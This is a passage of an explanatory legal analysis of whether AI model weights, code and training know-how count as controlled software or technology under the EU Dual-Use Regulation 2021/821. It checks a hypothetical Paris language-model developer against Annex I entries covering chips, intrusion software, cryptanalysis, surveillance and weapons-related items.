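# Model weights as controlled items under the EU Dual-Use Regulation 2021/821

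## How EU export control works and what a model developer might send abroad

The EU Dual-Use Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, requires exporters in the European Union to get a licence before sending abroad certain goods, software and technology that have both civil and military uses. It also lets authorities stop some exports of unlisted items based on how the recipient intends to use them. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted the regulation on 20 May 2021. It has applied since 9 September 2021, when it replaced a 2009 regulation, and it directly binds exporters in every Member State.

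Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Annex I, the EU's common list of dual-use items whose export needs a licence, has no entry that names AI models or their weights. A developer will therefore usually need no licence to send weights to an ordinary commercial customer abroad. But a model built for one particular listed item may fall under that item's entry. Weights intended for use in chemical weapons can require a licence even if they are not on the list, and a Member State may have a rule of its own.

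This is still the position under the version of Annex I in force since 20 November 2026. The Commission announced that version on 14 September, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 19 November as Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288. *Check your material master*, a guide from the export-compliance software company AEB, lists the additions: equipment for making and cleaning chips, more types of integrated circuit, power switches, a ceramic powder, technology for gas-turbine compressors, and some information-security libraries. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) lists much the same items, as does Bollhalder's *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste* (2026), a briefing for Swiss exporters. None of them mentions an AI model. All three are summaries that rely on the Commission's announcement, so they hardly count as separate checks and could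 have missed a small change of wording, but they would not have missed a new heading for AI models. The new entries do cover some advanced computing chips, so the EU now controls certain chips of the kind developers use for AI, but not the trained models.

The EU AI Act is a separate law that regulates AI models that providers place on the Union market. It does not license exports, so a developer that meets all its duties under the AI Act must still work out whether and how export controls apply.

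### Who does what

Export control exists mainly to stop the spread of weapons and the means of making them. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution obliges all states to control materials, equipment and technology that could help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and the EU system partly fulfils that duty. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Regulation, add regional peace and stability, human rights and international humanitarian law. The 2021 text gives human rights more weight than the 2009 law did, through a special control on surveillance technology that a government might use against its own population.

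The EU writes the common list of controlled items (Annex I), national authorities decide on licences, and exporters classify their own items. The list comes largely from four international groups of states. The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree by consensus on lists of conventional arms and dual-use items, matters most for computing. The Commission then adds the agreed changes to Annex I by delegated act, a regulation that amends parts of a law within limits the law sets. It did this six times between September 2021 and December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Report on the delegation of power to adopt delegated acts* (2026).

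Member States, not the Commission, issue export licences, which are legally called "authorisations". Each Member State names a competent authority, such as BAFA in Germany or the economy ministry's dual-use office (SBDU) in France. Officials from the Commission and the Member States discuss problems of interpretation in the Dual-Use Coordination Group. Its 2024 agenda included how to control technology sent electronically and who counts as the "exporter", both of which are important for AI developers.

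Exporters decide for themselves whether a product fits an entry on the control list, as no official classifies it in advance. If it does fit, they apply for an export authorisation and must tell the authority who the end user is, where the item is going and what it is for. Exporters must also keep detailed records for five years, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. This system relies on companies knowing that they are exporters. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that some companies and researchers working on AI may not know this, or that a control could apply to their algorithms, data or models.

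The EU export control system covers a large volume of trade, and refusals are uncommon. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026) values authorised dual-use trade in 2024 at €77.6 billion, or 3% of the EU's goods exports to the rest of the world. This trade involved 133,470 authorisations and notifications. Two thirds of them fell under EU general export authorisations, which are standing permissions that any exporter may use for certain destinations if it meets the published conditions. Member States reported 487 refusals, about one for every 38 of the 18,549 individual licences. Comparing refusals with the total number of authorisations and notifications would make officials look more lenient than they are, because they do not assess shipments under general authorisations case by case. Member States also reported 270 infringements, up from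 192 the year before.

### Reading a code in Annex I

Each entry in Annex I has a code such as 3B501 or 4E001. The opening digit gives one of ten categories:

| Digit | Category |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nuclear materials, facilities and equipment |
| 1 | Special materials and related equipment |
| 2 | Materials processing |
| 3 | Electronics |
| 4 | Computers |
| 5 | Telecommunications and information security |
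| 6 | Sensors and lasers |
| 7 | Navigation and avionics |
| 8 | Marine |
| 9 | Aerospace and propulsion |

The letter in an item's code shows its type: A for equipment and components, B for test, inspection and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. "Technology" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. It means specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product.

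The last three digits are a serial number, and the first of them shows roughly where the control came from. A 0 means the Wassenaar Arrangement, 1 the Missile Technology Control Regime, 2 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 3 the Australia Group (chemical and biological items) and 4 the Chemical Weapons Convention. A 5 means the 500 series, which covers items that EU states agreed to control without unanimous agreement in an international regime. *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, from the European Studies Unit at the University of Liège, describes controls of this type in the 2025 update. So 3B501 covers electronics production equipment that the EU controls without unanimous agreement in a regime, and 4E001 covers computer technology whose control came from Wassenaar.

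Most D and E entries cover software or information for a machine, material or program that another entry describes, usually with a technical threshold below which the ordinary commercial version is not controlled. An exporter of a controlled machine tool therefore also has to check whether the tool's software and design drawings are controlled. Controls on technology attach to a specific controlled item, as the SIPRI paper explains, and software is controlled if an entry describes it or if someone specially designed or modified it for a listed item. No entry describes an AI model, and a general-purpose model was not specially designed for any listed item, so the list provides very little basis for controlling its weights.

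### The Paris developer and the parts of its model

A hypothetical company in Paris has built a large language model with 400 billion parameters, the usual term for individual weights. It trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments into which developers split text for training. The company stores each parameter in two bytes, so the complete weights take up 800 gigabytes. They would fit on one portable drive and take about eleven minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

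Making the file took far longer. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which here gives 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Anyone who receives the weights gets the result without repeating that work, which is the main reason people consider controlling weights. The company keeps its weights closed, meaning that it holds them itself and lets customers use the model only through an online service, whereas open weights are those anyone may download.

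Weights are only one of the things a model developer could send abroad. SIPRI's Brockmann distinguishes algorithms, training data and the trained model, and links them to the stages of development, in which a developer decides what the model is for, gathers and prepares data, chooses a learning method and then trains the model. A more detailed breakdown is useful for licensing.

| What might leave Paris | What it consists of | What the recipient can do with it |
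|---|---|---|
| Weights | The 800-gigabyte file | Run the model, or train it further, given suitable code and enough chips |
| Inference code | Programs that load the weights and produce answers | Little without weights; open software can often replace it |
| Training code | Programs that spread the learning process over thousands of chips | Train a new model, given data and chips |
| Data | 15 trillion tokens, very roughly 60 terabytes of text, plus smaller hand-made sets | Train or improve another model |
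| Documents | Design notes, settings, records of runs that failed | Avoid expensive mistakes |
| Staff knowledge | What engineers can explain or demonstrate | The same, with someone there to answer questions |
| Remote access | An account on the company's online service | Use the model on the company's terms, without a copy |

Data recipes, training code, settings and staff experience can together be called training know-how, the information and skill a developer needs to build a model. A recipient that gets only the weights has the current model but may be unable to build the next one. A recipient that gets only the know-how needs a great many chips and some months to train a model, but after that does not depend on the developer in Paris.

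A single contract can cover several rows of the table. If a customer outside the EU wants the model on its own servers, the company would send the weights, the inference code and a manual, and probably an engineer for a week to get everything working. The company would have at least three items to classify, and the engineer's advice may count as technical assistance, for which the Regulation has separate rules. If the same customer only opens an account on the online service, no copy of the weights leaves the company's machines.

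How specialised a model is also matters. Brockmann suggests that exporters look at the choices made during development, since a developer's intended use for the model is often clear from carefully labelled data. A licensing official would have some evidence of the intended use of a model trained only to interpret returns from one type of listed sonar, but almost none for the Paris model, which drafts contracts, fixes code and also answers questions about sonar. Brockmann does not think the list could simply be extended to cover such general models, because controls on every transfer of widely applicable models and data would, in his view, seriously disrupt AI development and ordinary trade.

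### The order of questions

Before anything leaves, the Paris company has to work through these questions, and an official at the SBDU who received its application would go through the same ones:

1. Are weights software in law, or technology, or neither?
2. Does any entry in Annex I cover the weights, or the know-how behind them?
3. If an entry does, does an exemption for published material or basic research apply?
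4. Is the planned transfer an export, and what rules apply when people carry the knowledge instead of files?
5. Does the intended end use bring unlisted weights under control, through Article 4 or Article 5?
6. Does a national control list add a requirement of its own?

Under Article 3 of the EU regulation, exporters need a licence for items listed in Annex I and may need one for certain unlisted items, so checking Annex I alone is not enough. In the European Commission's figures for 2024, "other/non-listed items" accounted for 8% of the value of individual and general authorisations. This category also includes some listed items, so the share for unlisted items must be smaller.

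The rules for unlisted items also vary within the EU. In Flanders and Wallonia, an exporter needs a licence as soon as it has grounds for suspecting one of the weapons-related or military uses in Article 4, according to a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). The common EU rule applies later, when the authority informs the exporter of such a use or when the exporter is aware of one and must notify the authority. Some states also keep national control lists, and the Commission published a new compilation of them in July 2026. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that a state can use the compilation to require a licence for an item that only another state has listed. A developer in Antwerp and one in Paris could therefore have different duties when exporting the same files.

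Under the six questions, the Paris company would most likely not need a licence to send the model to a Canadian insurer that wants it to sort claims. It would need one for a buyer that it knows to be working on nerve agents, and would have to notify the French authorities before sending anything, even though the 800 gigabytes are the same. The remaining questions are for lawmakers: who could add an AI entry to Annex I, why nobody has, how to word an entry that covers this model without covering much of the software industry, and how an authority would notice that a file had been sent abroad.

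## Deciding whether weights are software, technology or neither

Annex I does not mention model weights, so an exporter has to test them against general definitions. The wording below comes from *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003*, which replaced all of Annex I in November 2025. According to AEB, the version in force since 20 November 2026 updates certain technical definitions, but AEB's summary does not name them. Anyone relying on a particular phrase should check it in the newer text.

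| Term | Core of the definition |
|---|---|
| Software | "one or more 'programs' or 'microprograms' fixed in any tangible medium of expression" |
| Program | "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process", in a form that a computer can execute or that someone can convert into one |
| Technology | "specific information necessary for the 'development', 'production' or 'use' of goods" |
| Technical data | Technology in recorded form, such as blueprints, "models, formulae, algorithms, tables" and manuals |
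| Technical assistance | Technology in the form of instruction, skills, training, working knowledge or consulting |
| Development | "all phases prior to serial production", including design, design data and prototypes |
| Production | "all production phases", including manufacture, assembly, inspection and testing |
| Use | "operation, installation (including on-site installation), maintenance (checking), repair, overhaul and refurbishing" |
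| Required | The portion of technology "peculiarly responsible for achieving or extending the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions" |

### Weights as software

The tangible-medium requirement does not prevent weights from counting as software. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), which gives research organisations non-binding guidance on export control, explains that software must exist in a tangible medium at some point but may travel electronically. The Paris developer's 800 gigabytes meet this requirement because they are stored on disks.

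It is much less clear that weights are a "sequence of instructions". For example, a small program might read two numbers, multiply each by a weight, add the results and print "yes" if the total is above zero. With weights of 1 and −1, it prints "yes" whenever the first number is larger than the second. With weights of −1 and 1, it prints "yes" whenever the second is larger. The computer follows the same instructions in the same order both times, but the program makes a different comparison. In a language model, the inference code likewise sets the order of the steps and the weights determine the output, though there are far more weights and many more layers of arithmetic.

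On a literal reading, the inference code is the program and the weights are data. Two definitions in Annex I support this reading. The definition of "digital computer" describes equipment that stores "data or instructions" and processes data by means of a stored sequence of instructions, so it distinguishes data from instructions. The definition of "user-accessible programmability" also distinguishes replacing a program from setting a device's controls, "including entry of parameters". This is weaker evidence because a device's settings have little in common with 400 billion trained parameters except the name.

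The definition of "contouring control", which concerns machine tools, gives some support for treating weights as instructions. Its "instructions" specify the next position and the feed rate, so numbers can be instructions. But unlike a coordinate, which specifies where the machine goes next, no single weight specifies anything for a computer to do.

A more practical argument for counting weights as software is that a recipient can easily replace the inference code. A definition that covers only the code would therefore miss the part of the model that is expensive to produce. This is a good reason to amend the definition, but a weak reason to think that it already covers weights.

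Classification may also depend on how the weights are packaged. Some file formats store the order of operations together with the weights, and a developer can build weights and code into a single application. Ordinary programs also contain constants, tables and images, which exporters do not normally classify separately. A complete model package is therefore probably software, while a file of bare weights probably is not. This is awkward for a licensing system, because an engineer could change a model's classification by saving it in another format.

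### Weights as technology

Weights fit the form of technical data fairly well, since they are information recorded on a disk and the list of examples includes "models". The list has also included "algorithms" since November 2025. *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), an unofficial table of changes, records this addition and notes that the General Notes stayed the same. Neither word settles whether weights are technology. "Models" appears between diagrams and formulae, which suggests engineering models. An algorithm is a procedure, such as the method that adjusts weights during training, and the weights are its result. Both words are only examples of the forms that technology may take, and the information must still be specific and necessary for the development, production or use of some goods.

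The Regulation does not define "specific information". The European Commission's guidance lists material that is generally not specific enough, including brochures, block diagrams without detailed data, key performance indicators and general descriptions of a process. By that standard, the Paris company could send a prospective customer its benchmark scores and a simple diagram of the model's architecture without sending technology. The weights are far more detailed, but unlike a manual, they do not show an engineer how to build something. The file contains only numbers, and the engineer has to run the model to get any use out of them.

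The harder problem is to say which goods the weights are for. There are three candidates:

- **The model itself.** Weights are certainly necessary to operate it. But the EU text refers to "goods", which is an odd word for a file, whereas the Wassenaar definition that SIPRI quotes refers to "a product", which suits a model better. Some technology entries in Annex I also extend to listed software, so "goods" may not mean hardware alone. Even then, the weights are most of the model, and it is strange to call a thing the information necessary for its own use.
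- **The chips that run it.** Annex I now lists some advanced computing chips. A chip works perfectly well without this particular model, however, so the weights are not necessary for its use.
- **Whatever a customer designs with it.** An engineer may ask the model for help with a turbine blade. If she could design the blade without it, the weights are useful but not necessary.

Training know-how fits the definition of technology much more easily than weights do. A data recipe, a record of failed runs and an engineer's advice are all specific information about how to develop something, and the advice is also a clear example of technical assistance. However, this know-how is not tied to a listed product.

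Weights could also count as technology if the model can reproduce technical information from its training data. Suppose a developer trains a model on a manufacturer's confidential manual for a listed item, and the model can reproduce the manual when prompted. Sending the weights then gives the recipient the manual in another form, and an authority could reasonably treat the transfer as an export of the manual. This argument would apply only to models that can reproduce such material, not to weights in general.

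### The General Technology Note and "required"

Even if weights are technology, that alone does not bring them under control. The General Technology Note, which governs the technology entries in Categories 1 to 9, limits control to technology "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item. An exporter can apply it in this order:

1. Find a listed item that the information relates to.
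2. Find a technology entry for that item, and check whether it covers development, production, use or only some of these.
3. Ask whether the information is specific and necessary for one of the activities covered.
4. Ask whether it is "required", meaning peculiarly responsible for reaching the performance, characteristics or functions that put the item on the list.
5. Check the exceptions, which include published information, basic scientific research and the minimum needed to install, operate, maintain or repair goods that are unlisted or already licensed.

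Technology that meets these tests remains controlled even if the recipient could also use it for unlisted goods. For example, the production method for a listed alloy is still controlled if it also works for an unlisted one.

The fourth step matters most, and the European Commission's guidance illustrates it with analogue-to-digital converters, chips that turn a continuous signal into numbers. One entry in the list at the time covered converters with a resolution of at least 16 bits and a rate above 65 million samples per second. Information had to deal with both parameters to contain the required technology. A document explaining how to reach that rate but not that resolution did not qualify, and neither did a production manual for 16-bit converters that ran below that rate.

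Suppose the Paris company trains a small model on a chipmaker's confidential designs, and the model produces working layouts for converters that pass both thresholds. An official could argue that the model's weights are peculiarly responsible for that performance. If the layouts reach the resolution threshold but never the speed threshold, the argument fails, as it does for the manual.

The same test hardly works on the company's general model. The definition of "required" covers "only that portion" of technology "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance. A company can remove a sensitive chapter from a manual and send the rest, but it cannot cut the converter knowledge out of a large model this way, because that knowledge is spread across the same weights that help the model draft a contract. An official would have to treat all 800 gigabytes as required for converters, which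 is a strained reading of "peculiarly responsible", or accept that the weights are not required for them.

Category 0, which covers nuclear items, has its own note with a looser test. The note controls technology "directly associated with" listed nuclear goods, whether or not it is "required" for them. A model trained specifically on reactor design data could therefore come under control more easily than a comparable model for electronics, but its weights would still need a link to a listed item. An all-purpose model has no such link, so classifying its weights as technology does not make them controlled.

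### SIPRI's classification and the lack of a settled answer

In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, Brockmann writes that states may control AI models, algorithms and training data as either software or technology, and that all three could "conceivably" be technical data. He quotes the older wording, which did not include "algorithms". The current EU text does, so it supports him more directly on that point.

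Brockmann reaches different conclusions for learning algorithms, training data and trained models. Basic learning algorithms have so many applications that they would usually not be "required", even where the finished model is controlled. Carefully labelled training data is easier to connect to a listed item. For a trained model, Brockmann would look at how far it enables particular technical characteristics in the development, production or use of a listed item. This assessment is easiest with arms producers, because many of them prepare their own data or commission a special set.

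This is a sensible way to examine a specialised model, but it leaves open when a model is software and when it is technology, which are subject to different tests. Software can be controlled if it was "specially designed or modified" for a listed item, and SIPRI reports that states differ in how strictly they read that phrase. It also reports that many states are unclear about how to apply the international standards to AI, and recommends that they publish guidance on both tests.

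The United States classed model weights as technology when it wrote a control entry for them in January 2025, but that does not bind anyone in the EU. The European Commission's guidance illustrates its definitions with radar, satellite navigation, converters and steel, and advises exporters in doubt to consult their competent authority. An answer from the French authority would help a company in Paris but would not bind the German authority. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union could give an interpretation that all Member States must follow, and SIPRI's analysis cites no judgment on the point.

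### What the label changes

Whether a general model's weights count as software or technology makes no difference under Annex I, because they are not listed as either. For a specialised model, or under any future entry for AI, the classification could determine whether the developer needs a licence.

| | Weights as software | Weights as technology |
|---|---|---|
| Entries to check | Those with the letter D | Those with the letter E |
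| Usual link to a listed item | Specially designed or modified for it | Required for it |
| Exemption specific to this label | Ordinary retail sale, if users can install the product without substantial help | Basic scientific research, and the minimum needed for a patent application |
| Supplies for an item already licensed | The minimum necessary object code | The minimum necessary technology |

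The last row could cause trouble in practice. Suppose a company has a licence to export a listed sonar and later has to send the customer the weights the sonar needs to operate. If weights are technology, the exception for the minimum needed to operate licensed goods could cover them. If they are software, the matching exception covers only "object code", which Annex I defines as an executable form that a programming system has compiled. Nobody compiles weights in that sense, so the company might need a second licence to send them.

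The classification also affects whether a general export authorisation applies. These authorisations define their scope partly by reference to Annex I entries, so a company that misclassifies its weights may rely on one that does not cover them.

Treating weights as neither software nor technology would produce the strangest results. The Regulation's definition of export, which the European Commission's guidance reproduces, covers the electronic transmission "of software or technology". On a literal reading, sending the Paris company's weights to a foreign server would then not be an export, but carrying them out of the EU on a drive could still be one. The gap would extend beyond Annex I, because the end-use controls on unlisted items also require an export. A court reading the Regulation in light of its purpose would have good reason to avoid that outcome, even if the literal case for "neither"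 is respectable.

Until there is an official decision on how to classify weights, the Paris company should check its weights against both product groups D (software) and E (technology), and treat the inference code as software and the training know-how as technology. It should also record its reasons, because a customer's request for a specialised version of the model could change the classification.

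## Checking weights and training know-how against the entries in Annex I

No entry in Annex I names model weights, so the Paris company has to check whether its files might fit an entry that describes them in other terms. A few entries have names that suggest AI but cover hardware. Other entries cover software or technology for a specific task, such as breaking encryption, and a model built for that task could meet them.

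Most of these entries have kept the same code and much the same wording for years. Neither AEB nor The Brussels Times reports that the November 2026 update removed or renumbered any of them. Before relying on an entry, the company should still check its code and any thresholds against Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288.

### Neural chips and neural computers

Entry 3A001.a.9 covers neural network integrated circuits. It sets no performance threshold and does not define the term, which dates from the 1990s, when such chips were rare. A maker of AI chips therefore has good reason to ask its authority how it reads the entry. The entry matters much less to a model developer, because weights are not a circuit. The matching technology entry, 3E001, covers information for developing or producing the chip, and loading weights onto a finished chip is only use.

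Entry 4A004 covers a few unusual kinds of computer, including "neural computers", which it defines as devices that imitate neurons and whose hardware can itself change the weights and number of the connections between their parts, based on earlier data. The Paris company's servers keep the weights in ordinary memory, and during training a program, rather than the hardware itself, calculates new values and writes them back.

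A developer that trained weights for a true neural computer would have to check 4E001 more closely, because it covers technology for the use of a listed computer as well as for its development and production. Even then, the machine is listed because its hardware can change its own connections, and no particular set of weights gives it that ability.

### Computers and advanced chips

Entry 4A003 covers digital computers above a set level of "adjusted peak performance", which Annex I defines as the rate at which a computer adds and multiplies floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. Scientific simulations need that precision. The Paris company stores its weights in 16 bits, and most of the arithmetic in a language model uses numbers of about that length or shorter. A computer could therefore be excellent for AI and still have a modest adjusted peak performance.

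The 500 series now covers some AI hardware, after the Commission added items in 2025 that had stalled in the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' briefing *EU updates dual-use control list*. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* lists the new entries 3A501.a.16, headed "integrated circuits", and 4A507, which covers computers, electronic assemblies and components containing such circuits. ESU describes the chips added that year as advanced computing circuits, such as field-programmable logic devices, whose logic a user can reconfigure after manufacture.

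The 2026 update also added chips with one or more digital processing units, The Brussels Times reports. Nearly every computer chip has such a unit, so the technical thresholds must determine which ones need a licence. Several Member States, including France and Finland, also have national lists covering certain emerging technologies, according to Hogan Lovells. If the Paris company ships a customer a server with the model installed, it has to check the server against all of these entries. None of the hardware entries applies if the customer has its own chips and receives only a file.

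The list also covers know-how for making chips:

- 3E001 covers technology for developing or producing listed chips and the machines that make them.
- 3E002 covers technology for certain processor cores, even where the finished chip is not listed.
- 3E505, new in 2025, covers technology for developing or producing circuits with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current.

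An engineer who emails a production recipe for such a transistor to a colleague in Singapore is sending listed technology. The recipe for training the Paris model, including its data mixture, learning rates and notes on failed runs, is not listed technology because it does not help anyone develop or produce a chip, no matter how advanced the chips used for training were.

The best counterargument relies on the word "use" in 4E001. Suppose this entry extends to the new 4A507 computers. Training a model is one way to operate such a computer, and good know-how lets it do far more useful work per second. Say the Paris company has 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The training run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations then takes about 104 days. Better code that raises the rate to 6 × 10¹⁴ per chip shortens the run to about 69 days.

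That saving is worth a lot of money, but the code probably still fails the "required" test, because it is not responsible for the performance that puts the computer on the list. If the entry is based on the chips' rated performance, as such entries usually are, the rating is the same on day 69 as on day 104, and the company's code only reduces how much of that performance is wasted. The answer would be much less clear if the entry were based on the performance of a whole cluster on real training work.

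Two software entries for the chip industry could cover a specialised model. Entry 3D006 covers certain design software specially designed for circuits with gate-all-around transistors, so a model trained to lay out those circuits would be a candidate. Entry 3D507, from the 2025 update, covers software designed to extract layout data in GDSII, a standard file format for chip designs, or an equivalent. Engineers use such software to recover a chip's design from microscope images, and neural networks are good at recognising patterns in images. A vision model trained for this job could fall under 3D507, if weights count as software.

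### When a model is "specially designed"

Many of the software entries apply only to software "specially designed" for a particular item or task, a phrase Annex I uses often but never defines. Other entries say "specially designed or modified", and a few, like 3D507, say just "designed".

Suppose the Paris company fine-tunes a copy of its model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, chosen to show how to break into computers. Suppose also that the company's next general model, trained on a broad mix of data, is just as good at this, with both models solving 60 of 100 test problems. An entry for software specially designed or modified for breaking into computers covers the fine-tuned copy but not the general model, though a recipient could do equal harm with either.

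This result is odd, but it follows from the wording, which makes the developer's purpose the test. SIPRI describes a reading based more on what software can do, under which it can meet the criterion if it enables a specific function, or specific technical parameters, in a controlled item. Taken alone, that reading would cover too much, because a listed sonar may need an ordinary operating system that nobody designed for sonar. For "specially" to add anything, the developer must have intended the function.

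The amount of work in the fine-tuning should not matter. If the company fine-tunes on 2 billion tokens, the rule of thumb gives 6 × 400 billion × 2 billion, or 4.8 × 10²¹ operations. That is one part in 7,500 of the original training, but the model has plainly been modified. Where an entry covers only "specially designed" items, a company could argue that the lawmakers left out "or modified" on purpose. An official could answer that the fine-tuned model is a new product with its own purpose. The official's answer seems better, since otherwise a developer could avoid the entry by starting from a general model.

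A developer can store the changes from fine-tuning in a small separate file, called an adapter, which the recipient combines with the general weights. An adapter with 1 billion parameters would take up 2 gigabytes, compared with 800 for the full model. If the company sends only the adapter, it is sending the specially designed part and should classify it as such, even though the adapter does nothing without the general weights.

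If the company sends both together, General Note 2 of Annex I offers a rough guide. Exporters may not defeat a control by putting a controlled component inside an uncontrolled product if the component is the principal element and can feasibly be removed. The note lists quantity, value and technological know-how as factors in deciding whether a component is the principal element. The adapter is trivial in quantity, but its value may be the reason the customer is buying. The note refers to "goods (including plant)", so its application to files is uncertain, but relying on that uncertainty would be risky for an exporter.

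Cases are harder when a developer trains a general model on hundreds of skills and deliberately includes a listed one. Most of the evidence would be in the company's own records of what data it bought, which tests it set as targets and what it promised customers. A contract with a single customer for a single listed task would be strong evidence of special design, but a training plan goal such as "improve security skills" would not be, at least on a strict reading of "specially". These are the cases where exporters most need the official guidance that SIPRI recommends.

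### Intrusion software

Entry 4D004 covers software specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver "intrusion software". To meet the Annex I definition of intrusion software, a program must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat protective countermeasures. It must also either extract or modify data, or change the normal path of a program so that it runs instructions from outside. The entry is relevant to AI because Annex I lists the tools for making and directing intrusion software, not the intrusion software itself.

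The copy that the Paris company fine-tuned for breaking into computers is a good candidate for control under 4D004. If its output includes code that defeats a computer's memory protections and then takes over a running program, that output is intrusion software, and the company modified the model to generate it. A model trained for debugging or reverse engineering is less likely to be covered, because the definition of intrusion software excludes debuggers and reverse-engineering tools. The general model can also write intrusion code, but it falls outside the entry because it was not specially designed to do so.

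The code around a model needs its own check. If the company adds a program that lets the general model scan a network, choose and launch an attack, and control the computers it has broken into, that program could meet 4D004 even if the weights do not.

The answer is less clear for technology. Entry 4E001.c covers technology for the development of intrusion software. The General Technology Note ties its "required" test to listed goods, and intrusion software is not listed, so on its wording 4E001.c may cover any information that is specific and necessary for that development. A training set of worked attacks with explanations could well qualify, so this is one of the few places where Annex I may cover a model developer's training know-how.

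The general weights might also meet it, if they count as technology at all. The company's best reply is that skilled people write intrusion software without its model, so the weights are useful but not necessary. This reply gets weaker as models find attacks that no human expert would have found.

The controls in 4E001 do not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The European Commission's text defines vulnerability disclosure as identifying, reporting or communicating a weakness to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them. If the model finds a flaw in a Japanese firm's software, the Paris company may send that firm a full report, including working attack code, without a licence under 4E001. The exception does not cover sending the same report to a broker who buys flaws to resell them.

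The exception applies to the technology entry, not to 4D004. Suppose a company wants to give a foreign software maker the fine-tuned model itself, so that the maker can search its own products for flaws. Whether the company needs a licence may then depend on whether weights are software or technology. If they are software, it needs one, even though its purpose is defensive.

### Cryptanalysis and ordinary encryption

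Annex I defines cryptanalysis as the analysis of a cryptographic system, or of its inputs and outputs, to derive confidential variables or sensitive data. Entry 5A004 covers systems designed or modified for cryptanalysis, 5D002 covers the matching software, and 5E002 covers the technology. Part of 5D002 covers software that performs or simulates the functions of 5A004 equipment, so that part depends more on what the software does than most entries do.

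A neural network that recovers secret keys from small changes in a chip's power consumption is a clear example. The developer trains it on recordings labelled with the right keys, and the network has no other use. The general Paris model can explain how such attacks work and perhaps help to carry one out. It is probably outside the entry, though less clearly than under 4D004. An official might say that in doing so the model performs a cryptanalytic function, but equipment in 5A004 must be designed or modified for cryptanalysis, and it would be strange if software needed a weaker link to cryptanalysis than the equipment whose functions it performs.

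Developers of specialised models in this field also have fewer exemptions. The retail-sale exemption for software does not apply to information-security software in Category 5, Part 2. That part has its own note exempting mass-market encryption products, but the note does not cover tools for breaking encryption.

Ordinary encryption is a more likely problem for the Paris company than codebreaking. A customer that runs the model on its own servers will want the inference software to encrypt traffic and stored files. Under Annex I's General "Information Security" Note, exporters must check such functions even when they are only part of another product. The inference package could therefore fall under 5D002 because of its encryption, unless an exclusion applies, while the weights remain unlisted. An EU general export authorisation covers many encryption products, so the company may not need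 an individual licence, but it would have to register and meet the conditions. According to AEB's summary, the 2026 update also added "certain libraries" in information security, so the company should check the code libraries in its package.

### Surveillance

The surveillance entries describe particular systems, and a model has to match several features at once to be covered. Entry 5A001.j covers systems that monitor internet traffic at the scale of a national network. They must analyse the traffic, extract content and metadata, and index the results. They must also be able to search by "hard selectors" (data about an individual, such as a name, email address or phone number) and map that person's relationships. Entry 5D001.e covers software specially designed or modified for police to run similar searches on data from a communications provider, and then map a target's contacts or track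 their movements.

A model trained to read the output of an interception system and map people's contacts could come under the software entries. A general-purpose model could do much of the same work if a police force gave it the intercepted messages, but its developer did not design it for that.

Annex I has no general entry for facial recognition. SIPRI suggests adding one, either through the Wassenaar Arrangement or at EU level, with technical parameters that would make it easier to classify the related models and training data. For now, the main control a facial recognition developer has to check is the end-use control on surveillance technology.

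### Nuclear, biological, missile and sensor models

In the nuclear category, 0D001 covers software specially designed or modified for listed nuclear goods, and 0E001 covers technology for those goods. The goods include reactors, control rods and gas centrifuge plants for separating isotopes. A model trained to improve the design of centrifuge rotors would probably meet 0D001 as software. It might also meet 0E001 as technology, because the test in the nuclear note is looser. A model for teaching physics students about fission meets neither entry.

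Among the biology entries, 2D352 is unusually close to what AI models do. It covers software for listed machines that assemble or synthesise DNA, if the software can design and build functional genetic elements from digital sequence data. A model that designs a sequence and then operates the machine could meet this description, but the case is weaker for a model that only proposes sequences, because the entry ties the software to the machine. Annex I also lists many pathogens and toxins in 1C351, and 1E001 covers technology required to develop or produce them. A model trained on confidential production data for botulinum neurotoxin is a plausible candidate for control under 1E001, but a general biology model is not, even though it may contain a good deal of information about fermentation.

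Entry 9D103 covers software specially designed to model, simulate or integrate the design of certain rockets and missiles. Annex I defines "missiles" as rocket and unmanned aircraft systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Engineers now train neural networks to replace slow physics simulations, and a network trained on simulations of such a missile would do what the entry describes. Entry 1D103 covers software specially designed to analyse reduced observables, such as how strongly an object reflects radar.

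Two less obvious entries show that the list can already cover something very like a trained model:

- 6D003 includes software specially designed to process data in real time from certain listed sonars and automatically detect, classify and locate divers or swimmers. A modern developer would naturally use a neural network for this.
- 1E002.g covers "libraries" specially designed or modified to let equipment work like listed detectors of chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive materials. Annex I defines such a library as a collection of technical information that may improve the performance of equipment when the equipment refers to it.

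The library entry could apply to model weights that replace a stored table of data. A detector may compare a sample with a table of known substances, or it may run the sample through a small network trained on the same substances. The network's weights are hard to describe as a "collection of technical information", but if an authority decided that they weren't one, it would leave the newer product uncontrolled while still controlling the older one.

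### Controlled information inside the weights

The entries for technology could also cover a model that can reproduce a confidential manual for a listed item. Its weights are arguably a copy of the manual, because a compressed or encrypted copy is still a copy, and researchers have shown that language models can reproduce passages of their training text.

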